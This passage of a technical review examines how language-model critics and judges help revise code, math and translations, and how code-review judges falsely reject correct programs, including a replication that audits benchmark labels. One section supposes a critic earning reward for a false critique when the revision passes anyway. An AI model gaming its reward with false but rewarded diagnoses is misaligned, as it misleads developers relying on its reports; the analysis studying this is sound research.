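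Two ablations changed how the training data was made. Replacing the preference judge made little difference as long as the new judge was reasonably good. Only PairRM, the least accurate judge tried, did clearly worse. Using the critic's own base model to judge the revisions worked about as well as using a stronger judge. Cutting the number of critiques to two, or the number of revisions to one, slightly lowered performance, but RCO still beat DPCO.

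People's opinions of critiques were also an imperfect guide to how useful the critiques were. In a comparison of only 40 question-answering examples, human evaluators preferred RCO's critiques to the untrained critic's by 42.5% to 22.5%, but slightly preferred the revisions based on the untrained critic's, by 42.5% to 37.5%. The evaluators found that DPCO's critiques were often more thorough but vaguer about what to do.

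### SCOPE: adding a reward for the critique itself

When every revision of a draft fails, a reward based only on passing tests can't rank the critiques. *SCOPE* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) adds a reward that doesn't depend on the revision. Its critic starts from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model trained to split formal proofs into smaller goals. The critic lists the conditions the program should meet, analyzes which ones the draft violates, and writes a checklist of edge cases, all in ordinary sentences without formal proof.

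The critic first learns this format from 528 examples by a larger model. Reinforcement learning then uses the reward

R = w₁ · R_dense + w₂ · R_sparse, with R_sparse = S(y₁) − S(y₀)

The dense reward measures how closely the critique matches the larger model's critique in meaning, and adds a quality score from GPT-5.2. Every critique gets this reward, whether or not the program improves. The sparse reward is the improvement in the program's test score, S, which gives partial credit for passing some of the tests. Zhang and colleagues argue that training becomes unstable without the dense reward, and that without the sparse reward the critic may learn to write plausible comments that don't help.

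The frozen generator was Qwen3-Coder-30B. The table shows how many problems it solved with each kind of feedback.

| Feedback | LiveCodeBench V6 (175) | BigCodeBench Hard (148) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36 | 51 |
| General critique from Qwen3-8B | 58 | – |
| Critique from Qwen3-8B after seeing test failures | 64 | 54 |
| SCOPE, untrained critic | 64 | – |
| SCOPE, after learning from examples | 62 | 62 |
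| SCOPE, after reinforcement learning | 69 | 63 |

On LiveCodeBench, giving the untrained critic the SCOPE prompt and letting the generator revise solved 28 additional problems. Training the critic on examples reduced that gain by two, and reinforcement learning then added seven, for a total of 33. On BigCodeBench, reinforcement learning added four solved problems and lost three, a net gain of one. The training problems came from earlier versions of LiveCodeBench, so the larger gain was on the benchmark closer to the training data.

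These ablations are stronger evidence for combining a structured critique with a second attempt than for the reward. Zhang and colleagues don't report a critic trained with only the dense or only the sparse reward, so their argument that both are necessary is untested.

### Can a false critique earn a high reward?

A test-based reward depends only on the revised program, not on whether the critique was true. Suppose a critic writes of the faulty `gcd`, "The stopping case is wrong. Start again with the standard version of Euclid's algorithm." The stopping case is correct, but a generator that has learned the algorithm will write it correctly, and the critique will receive a reward of 1. Training then makes the whole critique more likely, including the false sentence.

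One sample critique from Xie and colleagues comes close to this. The task was to count the substrings of a binary string that contain at most k zeros or at most k ones. The draft counted each group correctly but then added the two counts, which double-counts any substring that meets both conditions. For the string "01" and k = 1, it returns 6 instead of 3.

The critique briefly mentioned overlap, but it also wrongly claimed that the draft failed to consider every substring. Based on that claim, it suggested checking every substring with nested loops, which would give the right answer but more slowly. Such advice may help explain why 16.6% of the programs revised with CTRL ran out of time on LiveCodeBench, compared with 10.5% of the drafts.

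A critique can also help by giving away much of the solution. CTRL's prompt tells the critic not to give direct solutions, but another sample critique names the data structure to use and describes the algorithm step by step. This is harmless if the aim is a working program, but it makes a successful revision weaker evidence that the critic found the fault. *One Refiner to Unlock Them All* (2026), which trains a model to rewrite questions, penalises rewrites that make the correct answer much easier for another model to predict. A critic's reward could include a similar penalty.

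Critics can be useful without writing the code. In *Steer, Don't Solve*, Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained small critics to point out errors and give high-level guidance without commands or code changes. These critics raised six larger coding agents' resolution rates on real GitHub issues by 5.6 to 16.0 percentage points. After the first of two training stages, however, a model judge found that 18% of a sample of critiques recommended the wrong next steps.

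Some of the benefit of a critique may come from giving the generator a second attempt. Revisions made after CTRL's critiques had an average similarity to their drafts of 0.31, compared with 0.48 after self-criticism, so the generator was often rewriting much of the program. It also sampled its drafts with some randomness but always chose the most likely token when revising, which could raise the pass rate by itself. All the critics had this advantage, so it doesn't affect the comparison between them.

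The most informative control is to change only the critique. Kim and colleagues did this for writing tasks, where Qwen3-8B revised drafts that had an average score of 72.33.

| Feedback | Gain in score |
|---|---|
| None, only a request to improve the text | +0.97 |
| The same general advice for every draft | +1.01 |
| A critique of a different text | +0.55 |
| The critique of that text | +2.78 |

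About a third of the gain needed no critique, and the rest depended on the critique matching the text. The content may matter less for very small code models. In *Form, Not Content?*, İşcan (2026) gave models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters either information about real errors or a placebo in the same format with the useful content removed. The models passed the public tests on 10 of 40 hard cases with the real information and on 12 with the placebo. The sample is too small to show that the two are equally good.

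Kim and colleagues also made the reward depend on how the critique contributed to the revision. Their judge reads the draft, critique and revision together, and scores whether the critique identifies a real weakness, whether the reviser followed it and whether that aspect improved. A critic trained with this reward produced the gain of 2.78, compared with 2.11 when the critic was rewarded only for better revisions and 1.90 when it was rewarded only for critiques that looked good.

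This makes an irrelevant comment less likely to be rewarded for a good revision, but the reward still depends on a model's judgment of which weaknesses are real. Claude Opus 4.8 agreed with the original judge on the best of four critiques for 89.5% of the prompts, counting ties as agreement. But two judges can make the same mistake, so a critic trained on their scores could still learn to give false diagnoses that both accept.

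## Does more specific feedback lead to better revisions?

A critique can improve a revision by identifying the faulty place, by explaining what to change, or just by prompting a second attempt. The critics in the previous section could do all three at once, so their results don't show how much identifying the faulty place helps.

In early experiments, more specific feedback led to better revisions. In *Self-Refine* (2023), Madaan, Tandon and colleagues had a model comment on its own output and then revise it. The model sped up 27.5% of slow programs with specific comments, 26.0% with generic ones and 24.8% with none. When it had to reverse the sentiment of a review, it scored 43.2, 31.2 and 0 respectively. In *LLMRefine* (2023), Xu, Deutsch and colleagues trained a separate model to mark the place, type and severity of each error, which led to better revisions than coarser feedback did. In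 both experiments, the more specific feedback also contained more information.

### Step-by-step critiques against comments on the answer

*Process Supervision via Verbal Critique Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, 2026) argues that how finely a critique breaks down the work matters more than whether there is a critique. A critic reads the problem and the whole solution, then labels each step correct, partly correct or incorrect. It describes what is wrong with each partly correct step and gives a correction for each incorrect one. The generator then rewrites the solution, keeping the steps labelled correct. The critique and rewrite repeat until the critic finds no errors, up to a maximum of four rounds.

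Chen compared this with a coarser critique from the same critic. In that version, the critic saw only the final answer and wrote two or three sentences that could not mention a step, equation or line. A third method used no critic and took the most common of five answers from the generator.

The tests were GPQA Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions), AIME 2025 (30 mathematics contest problems) and LiveCodeBench. In each case, the critic and the generator were the same version of GPT-5.4, with the critic set to think longer.

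| Method | GPQA | AIME | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator alone | 92.8% | 26.7% | – |
| Vote among five answers | 89.9% | 88.9% | 41.7% |
| Critique of the final answer | 86.4% | 80.0% | 37.9% |
| Critique of each step | 94.9% | 90.0% | 50.0% |

Step-level critiques outperformed answer-level critiques by 8.5 points on GPQA, 10.0 on AIME and 12.1 on LiveCodeBench. Each result comes from a single run, and the AIME gap is only three problems. The GPQA gap is 17 questions, which is harder to attribute to chance.

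Chen concludes that the level of detail caused the difference, but the two critics also differed in what they read and how much they wrote. These differences matter in one of Chen's examples, where a solution to an AIME problem used a sound method but counted the case k = 0 twice. The answer-level critique recommended a different way of counting, so the generator switched methods and made a new mistake. The step-level critique marked the first four steps correct, explained the double counting in the fifth and gave the correction, which was to subtract 1. Only a critic that had read the steps could have written that critique.

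The two methods may also have used different numbers of rounds. The step-level scores are the best from up to four rounds, chosen using the test results. Chen describes the answer-level method as a comment followed by a new attempt, but doesn't say how many times this was repeated. If there was only one new attempt, the fair comparison is with one round of step-level critique, which scored 87.9% on GPQA, 63.3% on AIME and 38.5% on LiveCodeBench. Step-level critiques would then be barely ahead on two benchmarks and 17 points behind on AIME.

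### Why the largest gain is doubtful

On AIME, the generator scored 26.7% alone and 90.0% with step-level critiques. But a vote among five answers without a critic scored 88.9%, so voting accounts for nearly all of that gain.

The vote is also a reason to doubt the starting score. If single attempts are right 26.7% of the time, five attempts per problem would, on average, include a right answer for at most about 79% of the problems (1 − 0.733⁵). A vote can't choose an answer that never appeared, and it will often miss one that appeared only once. So the generator was very probably much better than 26.7% under the conditions of the vote.

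Other unaided scores are also doubtful. A single run on 198 questions can't produce 92.8%, and a single run on 30 problems can't produce the 11.7% that Chen gives for another generator. These scores probably came from a different set-up, which makes the gains over an unaided generator unreliable but doesn't affect the comparison between the two kinds of critique.

Chen also reports a correlation of 0.90 between the critic's lead over the generator and the improvement from its critiques. This fits poorly with the AIME result, where the gain was largest even though the critic and the generator had the same unaided score. Across the 11 model pairs with unaided scores, the correlation comes to about 0.64. Without two AIME pairs that share the same weak generator, it drops to about 0.1.

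Critiques appeared to lower scores on code when the models were open-weight. Generators that scored 78.9%, 70.0% and 70.0% unaided scored at most 15.4%, 36.3% and 41.2%, respectively, with critiques. Chen's explanation is that a critic that only reads code can't see the many faults that appear only when the program runs. But missing a fault doesn't make a program worse. A fall from 78.9% to 15.4% would mean that the revisions broke at least 80% of the correct programs. Either the critiques or the rewriting did that much damage, or the unaided scores again came from different conditions.

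### How much can a bare pass or fail do?

Model critics can be wrong, and their errors may hide the benefit of more specific feedback. *GraphInstruct* (Wei, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using a rule-based checker. Its benchmark has 800 instructions to write out a graph, which is a set of points joined by lines. A typical instruction asks for a connected graph with 15 points, 22 lines and at least two lines at every point. A program can check each requirement exactly.

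GPT-4o-mini had three rounds to produce each graph. The researchers varied only the feedback it received between rounds and scored the quality of the result from 0 to 1.

| Feedback between rounds | Quality | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| None, the model just tries again | 0.749 | – |
| Pass or fail | 0.795 | +0.046 |
| The kind of requirement that failed | 0.802 | +0.008 |
| The exact requirement, with expected and actual values | 0.810 | +0.008 |

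A pass-or-fail verdict alone produced 75% of the total gain. Each further level of detail helped a little. The researchers treat differences below 0.005 as too small to count. For comparison, two more rounds with the most detailed feedback raised quality from 0.810 to 0.821.

Much of the benefit of pass-or-fail feedback may come from stopping at a correct answer. The loop with a checker ends as soon as a graph passes, while the loop without one always returns its third attempt, even if an earlier one was right. Suppose the model learns nothing from its mistakes and each attempt succeeds half the time, whatever came before. The third attempt is then right 50% of the time, but a loop that makes up to three attempts and stops at the first success is right 87.5% of the time.

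Feedback didn't improve the results for one group of instructions, which asked for graphs that resemble real ones, such as social networks or molecules. Quality stayed between 0.750 and 0.754 across 24 combinations of number of rounds and level of detail. The graphs already met the requirements that the checker tested. They fell short on how closely their text matched real examples, but the checker didn't test this, so more specific feedback couldn't help.

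### Can a critique have too much detail?

Specific feedback need not be detailed, since a short comment can identify the exact words to change more clearly than a long one. *Feedback as an Interface* (Liu, Tomori and colleagues, 2026) separated detail from specificity in translation. Seven open models translated sentences from the British and German parliaments, then scored and commented on the translations. Another model rewrote each comment in a compact and a detailed version, with instructions to keep the score, the main issue and the recommendation.

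One German sentence said that heart disease causes more deaths "than all others combined", but the translation had "more than any other single factor". The compact comment listed this error and one other, with an instruction to the translator to fix both. The detailed comment listed the same errors, but also included what was right in the translation and why the score was fair.

| Translation | Average quality (xCOMET, out of 100) |
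|---|---|
| Original, unrevised | 83.46 |
| Revised with the original comments | 82.13 |
| Revised with compact comments | 83.30 |
| Revised with detailed comments | 80.67 |

Compact comments led to better revisions than detailed ones in all 42 combinations of translator and language direction, but the average quality of those revisions was still just below that of the unrevised translations. The top two rows cover a larger set of comments than the bottom two, so small differences between them mean little. On a smaller set, asking the model for a second version without giving it any comments raised quality by 0.39.

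Whether a revision helped also depended on how good the draft was. With the original comments, revision raised the scores of the German-to-Chinese translations, which were among the weakest, by 3.29 points and lowered those of the much better English-to-Spanish translations by 5.01. This fits the arithmetic of revision from the previous section.

Rewriting itself did some harm, since revisions scored 1.87 points lower than with the original comments even when the model barely changed the wording. Liu and colleagues therefore also asked the judges to write compact or detailed comments directly. The compact comments still led to higher-scoring revisions, but by 1.15 points instead of 2.63, on a different mix of models and languages. A compact comment was also less than half as long as the original on average, so the experiment can't separate the effect of less detail from the effect of fewer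 words. The scores came from an automatic metric, though a second metric gave consistent results on a sample.

An experiment with code is another reason to be careful about length. In *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) gave a coding agent hints for 400 C++ compilation errors. The hints were revision suggestions that a model wrote from the correct repair, but the model was not allowed to mention any file, function, variable or line.

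| Length of hint | Errors repaired |
|---|---|
| No hint | 44.5% |
| About 60 words | 47.0% |
| About 120 words | 49.5% |
| About 180 words | 53.5% |
| About 300 words | 48.2% |
| About 500 words | 49.8% |

The best hint added nine points without saying where to edit. The peak at 180 words may be partly luck, because the agent had one attempt per error and the longer hints differ from each other by less than two points. The longer hints also had different content, including step-by-step methods and lists of pitfalls. But all five lengths did better than no hint, which suggests that general advice can help when it is right.

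More detail can also help a great deal when it is raw evidence. *MoMHa* (2026) describes a model that repeatedly redesigns a harness, the program that makes a series of calls to another model. On a text-classification task, the best design reached 41.0% accuracy when the redesigning model saw only scores, 34.9% when it also saw written summaries, and 57.0% when it saw full records of each call. According to the paper, summaries hide which call failed. Judging code is a different task, but a general critique can lose the same information.

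### Detailed but wrong

In code repair, a critique can be worse than a generic request to fix the code. *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair* (Lalonde, Keddache and colleagues, 2026) repeated an earlier study in which models had one attempt to repair each of 394 Python programs. The kinds of feedback included a comment in the style of an expert programmer, written by GPT-4o-mini, and a generic request that gave no information about what was wrong.

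| Feedback | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Expert-style comment from a model | 50.2% | 56.0% |
| Report from a linter | 54.1% | 55.9% |
| Generic request | 57.5% | 62.5% |
| Test output | 60.4% | 66.6% |

The generic request beat the model-written comment by 7.3 points with GPT-4o and 6.5 with Claude. The original study found almost the same gaps. A likely reason is that GPT-4o-mini, which wrote the comments, is weaker than the models that received them, so some of its comments misled them. Lalonde and colleagues don't report how often the comments were right.

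They also tested 100 faulty Java programs, with GPT-4o-mini doing the repairs as well. It fixed 46 of 50 compilation errors after the generic request and 39 after the expert-style comment, a statistically significant difference. For the 50 logical errors, it fixed 43 and 37, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4o-mini had also inserted these errors, which may have made them easy for it to repair without help.

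Zhou and colleagues found a similar problem with judges built to write critiques. In their test, a generator wrote an answer, a judge scored and criticised it, and the generator could revise it up to nine times. The judge then chose among the versions. They compared this with two simpler methods. One kept the generator's first answer, and the other had the judge choose among ten answers written separately, without critiques.

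None of the six judges beat both simpler methods on average across mathematics, code and instruction following. Their scores ranged from 94.1% to 99.6% of the better method's score. The largest judge, with 70 billion parameters, still reached only 95.1%. The smallest Prometheus judge was much better at getting generators to revise, but the extra revisions didn't improve the final result.

Zhou and colleagues then read more than 100 of the revisions. Some judges gave high scores to wrong answers because they were easy to follow, so the feedback didn't prompt the generator to correct them. Others criticised small points of style in correct answers, and some of the resulting revisions made those answers wrong. These judges date from 2024, and newer ones are much better at telling correct code from faulty code. Still, the result shows that specific feedback isn't necessarily useful, since a comment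 about style can be very precise and have nothing to do with the error.

Correctness matters just as much for general guidance. In Hadhoud, Elsetohy and colleagues' *Idea First, Code Later* (2026), 19 models attempted 83 programming-contest problems with and without a written plan of the algorithm. The plans came before any code, so the study didn't test revision, but it shows how good and bad advice can affect results. The average share of problems solved rose from 23.2% without a plan to 37.7% with plans by the people who had set or tested the problems, but was 23.1% with plans the models wrote themselves. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 16.9% without a plan, 48.2% with expert plans and 19.3% with its own.

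A plan can also commit a model to a mistake. In one case, DeepSeek-R1's plan added a condition that wasn't in the problem, which ruled out valid solutions. A reviser that follows an incorrect critique could go wrong in the same way.

### Does marking the line help a model repair code?

*FLARE* (2026) comes closest to testing the effect of location alone. GPT-4o-mini revised programs using the results of running them, either with or without a predicted faulty line. Adding the line raised the share of correct programs from 50.3% to 54.9% on LiveCodeBench and from 53.8% to 58.5% on BigCodeBench. The rest of the feedback was the same, so the gain can reasonably be attributed to the location. Both versions included execution results, though, so the effect could differ for a judge that only reads the code.

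Even the correct location of a bug doesn't always help a model fix it. *Exploring Generalizable Automated Program Repair with Large Language Models* (2025) gave models the exact faulty line in several programming languages. This usually helped less than error messages from tests, and for PHP it lowered the accuracy of four of the six models. The line may draw a model's attention away from other code the repair has to change, but the results don't establish the cause.

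Some revisers can't use even very clear feedback. In one task described in *Seq@K* (2026), the tests called `any_account_below_zero`, but Qwen3 Coder Flash had named its function `below_zero`. The feedback showed the failed call, including the name. The model mentioned the mismatch in its explanation, yet none of its revisions defined a function with the right name. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fixed its code when given the same task and feedback. The researchers chose this single case because it was striking, but it fits Kim and colleagues' finding that a stronger reviser gains more from the same critique.

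People don't necessarily benefit from more specific hints either. *The Effects of Structured LLM-Generated Feedback on Programming Assignment Performance* (2026) compared three types of feedback for students: general feedback, feedback on a single issue, and a short diagnosis of the problem, its location and its impact. The type of feedback made no difference to whether students solved the assignment. Students who got feedback on a single issue made the smallest changes to their code.

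### The comparison that is still missing

Specific feedback seems most useful when the draft is mostly sound, the error is local and the critique is correct. If the approach is wrong, a correct plan helps more than the exact location of an error. If the critic is unreliable, a plain request to try again can be safer, although even that can make a good draft worse. A weak reviser may gain little from any of these kinds of feedback.

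How much of the benefit comes from specificity itself is still uncertain, because the experiments change other things along with it.

| Comparison | Source of the feedback | Same information? | Same length? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each step or only the answer (Chen) | Model | No, one critic didn't see the steps | No |
| Pass or fail, or the exact requirement (Wei and colleagues) | Rule-based checker | No, each level adds some | No |
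| Compact or detailed comment (Liu and colleagues) | Model | Main issue and advice only | No |
| Expert-style comment or generic request (Lalonde and colleagues) | Model or fixed sentence | No | No |
| With or without a suspect line (*FLARE*) | Program run plus a prediction | No, the line is extra | Nearly |
| Short or long hint (Li and colleagues) | Model that saw the correct repair | No | No |

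None of these experiments holds both information and length constant, and none compares marked tokens with a general suggestion on the same code. Hübotter and colleagues came closer in their work on training, where they applied the same kind of feedback either token by token or as one average for the whole program, but an equivalent test is still needed for revision.

For the faulty `gcd`, both critiques could say in the same number of words that the second argument never shrinks, but only one would also mark the tokens `a % b, b`. A third version could wrongly mark the stopping case, to measure how much a wrong location harms the revision. With the same reviser and enough different bugs, comparing the first two versions would show what the marks add, and the third would show how accurate a judge has to be before its marks are worth including.

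## Does asking for explanations and fixes make a judge reject correct code?

Asking a judge to explain and fix faults can change its verdict. The request might make the model check the code more carefully, or it might push the model to find faults that aren't there. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, reported that such requests made models reject far more correct programs. Farrag repeated the experiment with newer models and found that the effect was much smaller and that many of the supposedly correct programs the judges had rejected were faulty.

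### The original experiment

Jin and Chen used 737 pairs of short Python programs from HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs. Each pair has a written requirement, a correct program and a buggy one. Five models judged one program at a time under three prompts. The shortest asked only whether the code met the requirement, yes or no. The next also asked for a brief explanation. The longest asked for the verdict, then told a model that had answered "no" to explain the fault and fix the code. These are the averages across models and benchmarks:

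| Prompt | False rejection | False acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 41.9% | 11.5% |
| Verdict and explanation | 51.0% | 8.7% |
| Verdict, explanation and fix | 60.7% | 7.9% |

GPT-4o changed the most. On MBPP, it wrongly rejected 184 correct programs with the shortest prompt and 451 with the longest, while the number of buggy programs it accepted fell from 19 to almost none. Gemini 2.0 Flash changed much less. Its false rejection rate on HumanEval rose from 25.6% to 34.1%.

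The figures for individual models are not very stable. Under the longest prompt, Claude 4.5 Sonnet rejected 36% of the correct HumanEval programs in the main comparison and 46% in a later part of the same study. That 10-point gap is as large as this model's rise from the shortest prompt to the longest. But false rejections rose for every model on every benchmark, which is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

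### Why would a request for a fix change the verdict?

The request for an explanation and a fix could affect the verdict because the model reads the whole prompt before answering. The explanation can't, since the model writes it after the verdict. Jin and Chen argue that the request makes the model assume that a defect exists, a tendency they call over-correction. They also acknowledge that such a prompt may imply a stricter standard of review, so some of the rise in rejections could occur because the model interprets the task differently.

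Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 model explanations of false rejections by their main complaint. Of these, 48% claimed an error in the program's logic, often without giving an input on which the program failed. Another 14% added a requirement that wasn't in the task, 13% claimed an error at a boundary, such as `<` in place of `≤`, and 12% misread the requirement. Complaints about style or speed were rare.

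In 61 responses, GPT-4o's explanation contradicted its verdict. In 93% of these, it rejected the program and then described it as correct. A model that worked through the code before giving a verdict might have accepted these programs.

Whether the judge gives its reasons before or after its verdict may therefore explain the apparent conflict with the hardware reviews described earlier, where asking for reasons helped. In Mahmud's test, asking GPT-4.1 to trace the logic before the verdict cut false rejections from 59% to 19% but raised missed bugs from 2% to 9%. When it was asked to trace the logic after the verdict, false rejections were 61%.

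An earlier experiment, reported in Jin and Chen's *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025), also fits this account. GPT-4o accepted 52% of correct HumanEval programs when asked only for a verdict, and 11% when also asked for an explanation and a fix. It accepted 85% when another prompt had it describe what the program should do, describe what it does, and compare the two. That prompt moved the analysis earlier and dropped the request for a fix, so either change could have helped. The experiment included no buggy programs, so the new prompt may just have made the model more lenient.

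### Running the proposed fix against the original

Jin and Chen used judges' proposed fixes to catch false rejections. When a judge rejects a program and supplies a fix, their fix-guided filter runs both the original and the fixed program on the benchmark's tests and on extra inputs that GPT-4o generates from the requirement.

| What happens | Decision | Example with `gcd` |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass and give the same outputs | Accept the original | The judge rejects a correct version and rewrites it as a loop |
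| The original passes, the fix fails | Accept the original | The judge rejects a correct version and its rewrite never stops |
| The original fails, the fix passes | Keep the rejection | The judge rejects the faulty version and swaps the arguments |
| Both fail | Use only the benchmark's tests and ask the judge again, up to twice | A generated input is text instead of a number |

With the longest prompt, the filter cut the average false rejection rate from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval, from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP and from 51.0% to 24.0% on QuixBugs. The false acceptance rate rose by at most 2.5 percentage points for any model.

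This is a large improvement, but the filter relies partly on the benchmark's tests, and the study assumes that those tests reflect the requirement. A team with tests that good could run them on the submitted program and would need a judge less. The generated inputs are more useful in practice, because a team can compare two programs on the same input without knowing the right answer.

### What happened with newer models

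In November 2026, Farrag reused the original programs, prompts and filter code with six newer models as judges. Farrag added Java translations of the HumanEval programs, and before the main run checked the labels and removed programs that failed the check. The table shows how often each judge rejected the remaining correct programs.

| Judge | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
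|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 24.8% | 27.7% | 27.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 10.8% | 16.3% | 18.6% |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 10.1% | 14.6% | 18.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 8.3% | 13.9% | 14.6% |
| MiMo V2.6 Flash | 7.6% | 8.3% | 11.7% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 1.9% | 3.5% | 5.2% |
| All six | 10.6% | 14.0% | 16.0% |

All six models rejected a larger share of correct programs under the longest prompt, with an average increase of 5.4 percentage points. Most of the increase came from asking for an explanation. The false acceptance rate fell only slightly, from 1.0% to 0.8%.

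Farrag had decided in advance that a rise of five points would justify choosing a different prompt. The 95% confidence interval runs from 4.0 to 6.7 points, so the result doesn't settle whether the rise is that large. Farrag also tested two stronger models separately, and the rise was smaller in both. It was 1.9 points for Claude Opus 5.5, compared with 7.8 for Haiku, and 2.1 points for Qwen 3.7 Plus, compared with 8.3 for Qwen 3.8 Flash.

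For a direct comparison, Farrag also scored the new judges on the original Python programs with the original labels. The longest prompt raised false rejections from 14.9% to 20.3%, compared with a rise from 41.9% to 60.7% in the first study. The proportional increases are similar, at 1.37 times in the new study and 1.45 times in the old one, but the newer judges start from a much lower rate, so the increase affects fewer programs. Farrag can't say how much of the difference comes from the models, because the sampling settings, the system prompt and the means of access also changed.

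### How a wrong label turns a right rejection into an error

One MBPP task asks for the smallest natural number whose factorial is divisible by a given number n. For n = 7 the answer is 7, because 6! is 720, which is not divisible by 7. The program labeled "correct" in the benchmark returns 6. The scoring therefore counts a justified rejection of this program as a false rejection, and gives credit to a judge that misses the error and accepts it.

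Such labels can also exaggerate the harm done by a more demanding prompt. Suppose 100 programs are labeled "correct" but 8 of them are defective. With a short prompt, a judge rejects 4 of the defective programs and 4 of the 92 sound ones. With a longer prompt, it rejects 7 of the defective programs and 6 of the sound ones.

| | Short prompt | Long prompt | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured false rejection | 8 of 100 (8.0%) | 13 of 100 (13.0%) | 5.0 points |
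| True false rejection | 4 of 92 (4.3%) | 6 of 92 (6.5%) | 2.2 points |

More than half of the measured rise consists of the judge finding real defects.

Farrag's audit found several causes of wrong labels. The MBPP test code released with the original study defined its checks but never called them, so any program that loaded "passed", including 252 buggy ones. When Farrag called the checks, all 252 failed, and so did 26 of the 533 entries labelled correct. Those 533 entries came from only 91 tasks, so one defective program could count against the same judge several times.

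Errors affected the buggy programs too. More than half of the distinct buggy MBPP programs didn't compile, mostly because of bad indentation, which the prompt told judges to ignore. With the indentation restored, 28 of them matched a correct program exactly. If a judge followed the instruction and accepted one of these, its answer would be scored as a false acceptance.

For HumanEval, Farrag used HumanEval+, a stronger test set that adds many generated inputs to the original ones (*Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, 2023). Seventeen of the 164 "correct" programs failed.

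Even this audit missed defects. Farrag compared programs with proposed fixes and followed up the judges' objections, and found inputs on which 79 of the 424 audited "correct" programs failed. Many were Java translations with faults that the Python versions don't have, such as integer overflow. The last large round of checks confirmed 39 defective programs, and at least one judge's objections had already identified the defect in 29 of them.

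Farrag then recalculated the rates with labels adjudicated against the written requirements:

| Judges and labels | Verdict only | With explanation and fix | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original five models, original labels | 41.9% | 60.7% | 18.8 points |
| Newer six models, original labels | 14.9% | 20.3% | 5.4 points |
| Newer six models, audited labels, Java added | 10.6% | 16.0% | 5.4 points |
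| Newer six models, adjudicated labels | 3.7% | 5.9% | 2.2 points |

The adjudicated rates may be slightly too low. Farrag mostly checked programs that some judge had rejected, so defective programs that every judge accepted probably remain among the "correct" ones. Programs with ambiguous requirements also stayed in that group, which may raise the rates. Under a standard that counts 29 programs that fail only at a numeric limit as correct, the rates are 5.0% and 8.7%.

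Some of the complaints that Jin and Chen classified as unfounded were therefore probably right. But wrong labels probably don't explain most of their result, because the newer models were tested on the same programs with the same labels and rejected far fewer.

### Label errors in other benchmarks

*MHPP* (2024) had already attributed about 19% of the errors it examined on MBPP to unclear descriptions, missing constraints or wrong tests. In *CodeAssay* (2026), repairing a code benchmark's tasks and tests changed 170 of 1,890 correctness labels (9%), 83 from pass to fail and 87 from fail to pass. The overall pass rate therefore hardly changed, but scoring a judge against the old labels would have counted many correct verdicts as wrong.

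Wrong labels matter most when judges are nearly perfect, because the labels then cause a large share of the judges' apparent mistakes. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) compares the judge JEV with GPT-6 on 240 answers from HaluEval, a benchmark about whether answers are supported by a source. Both judges disagreed with the label on 26 answers, and human reviewers agreed with the judges on 24 of those. JEV scored slightly higher than GPT-6 on the original labels (87.5% to 86.7%), but GPT-6 scored higher after the labels were corrected (98.3% to 95.8%).

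When several judges contradict a label in the same way, the label is worth checking, but the judges aren't always right. Reviewers looked at 15 such items on JudgeBench, another test of judges. They supported the label on four and the judges on one, and couldn't decide on the other ten. Mahmud found only one hardware module that all 12 reviewers misjudged, and its specification didn't match the reference design.

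Wrong labels can also come from how researchers build a benchmark. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) describes cases where researchers insert an error into one of two answers and label the unaltered answer as better. If the unaltered answer is too short to be useful, the one with the small error may still be better. Researchers also copy wrong labels from older datasets into new benchmarks without checking them.

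### What does the longer review add?

Under Farrag's longest prompt, the judges correctly rejected buggy programs in 3,643 reviews. In 93.1% of these reviews, the proposed fix passed the task's tests. On the two strongest test suites, 85.1% of fixes passed, so some of the fixes on the other suites probably passed because the tests were weak.

The explanations looked even better. Farrag used two other models as graders, and they judged that the explanation identified the planted defect in 99.5% of the reviews. Each grader saw the correct program, the buggy one and the lines that differed, so it only had to match the explanation to a known change. The graders also rejected all 30 control explanations that Farrag had rewritten to blame an unchanged line. But nobody checked the grades against human judgement, and a planted change in a short function is easier to identify than most real faults.

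Jin and Chen had reported much lower figures, but they measured whether explanations matched the benchmark's bug type, which happened in only 38% to 75% of cases. In one of their examples, a function that counts digits had the loop condition `while n != 12`. The model correctly said that this condition ended the loop too early, but called the fault missing logic, while the benchmark classified it as a wrong value. That counted as a mismatch, although a developer could have found the faulty line from the explanation.

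Using the adjudicated rates, Farrag estimated what a team would get from 100 submissions, 10 of them buggy:

| | Verdict only | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Buggy programs rejected | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| Correct programs rejected | 3.3 | 5.3 |
| Share of rejections that are wrong | 25% | 35% |
| Fixes to buggy programs that pass the tests | none requested | 9.2 |

The longer review produces about two extra false rejections and about nine usable repairs. With the audited labels, the number of extra false rejections is 4.9. A system that uses only the verdict gets the extra false rejections without benefiting from the repairs. The longer review looks worthwhile for a developer who would otherwise have to find and fix each bug, but Farrag didn't measure how much time the repairs save or the false alarms take.

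A team might get both advantages by first asking for only a verdict, then asking for an explanation and fix only if the judge rejects the code. Farrag suggests this but didn't test it.

### When the fix breaks correct code

A false rejection does more harm if someone applies the fix that comes with it. Of 406 fixes to programs with the audited label "correct", 71 (17.5%) failed the tests or didn't run. Some changed the function's name or return type, and a few imported a package that wasn't available. Among the 121 fixes to programs that still counted as correct after adjudication, the share was 28.9% (confidence interval 14% to 44%).

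In the example of 100 submissions, applying every fix without testing would repair about nine buggy programs and break one or two correct ones. By the earlier break-even formula, this would improve the code overall if fewer than about 98% of the submissions were already correct. Real bugs are harder to repair than planted ones, so the break-even point is probably lower in practice. Running the tests before accepting a fix would prevent much of the damage.

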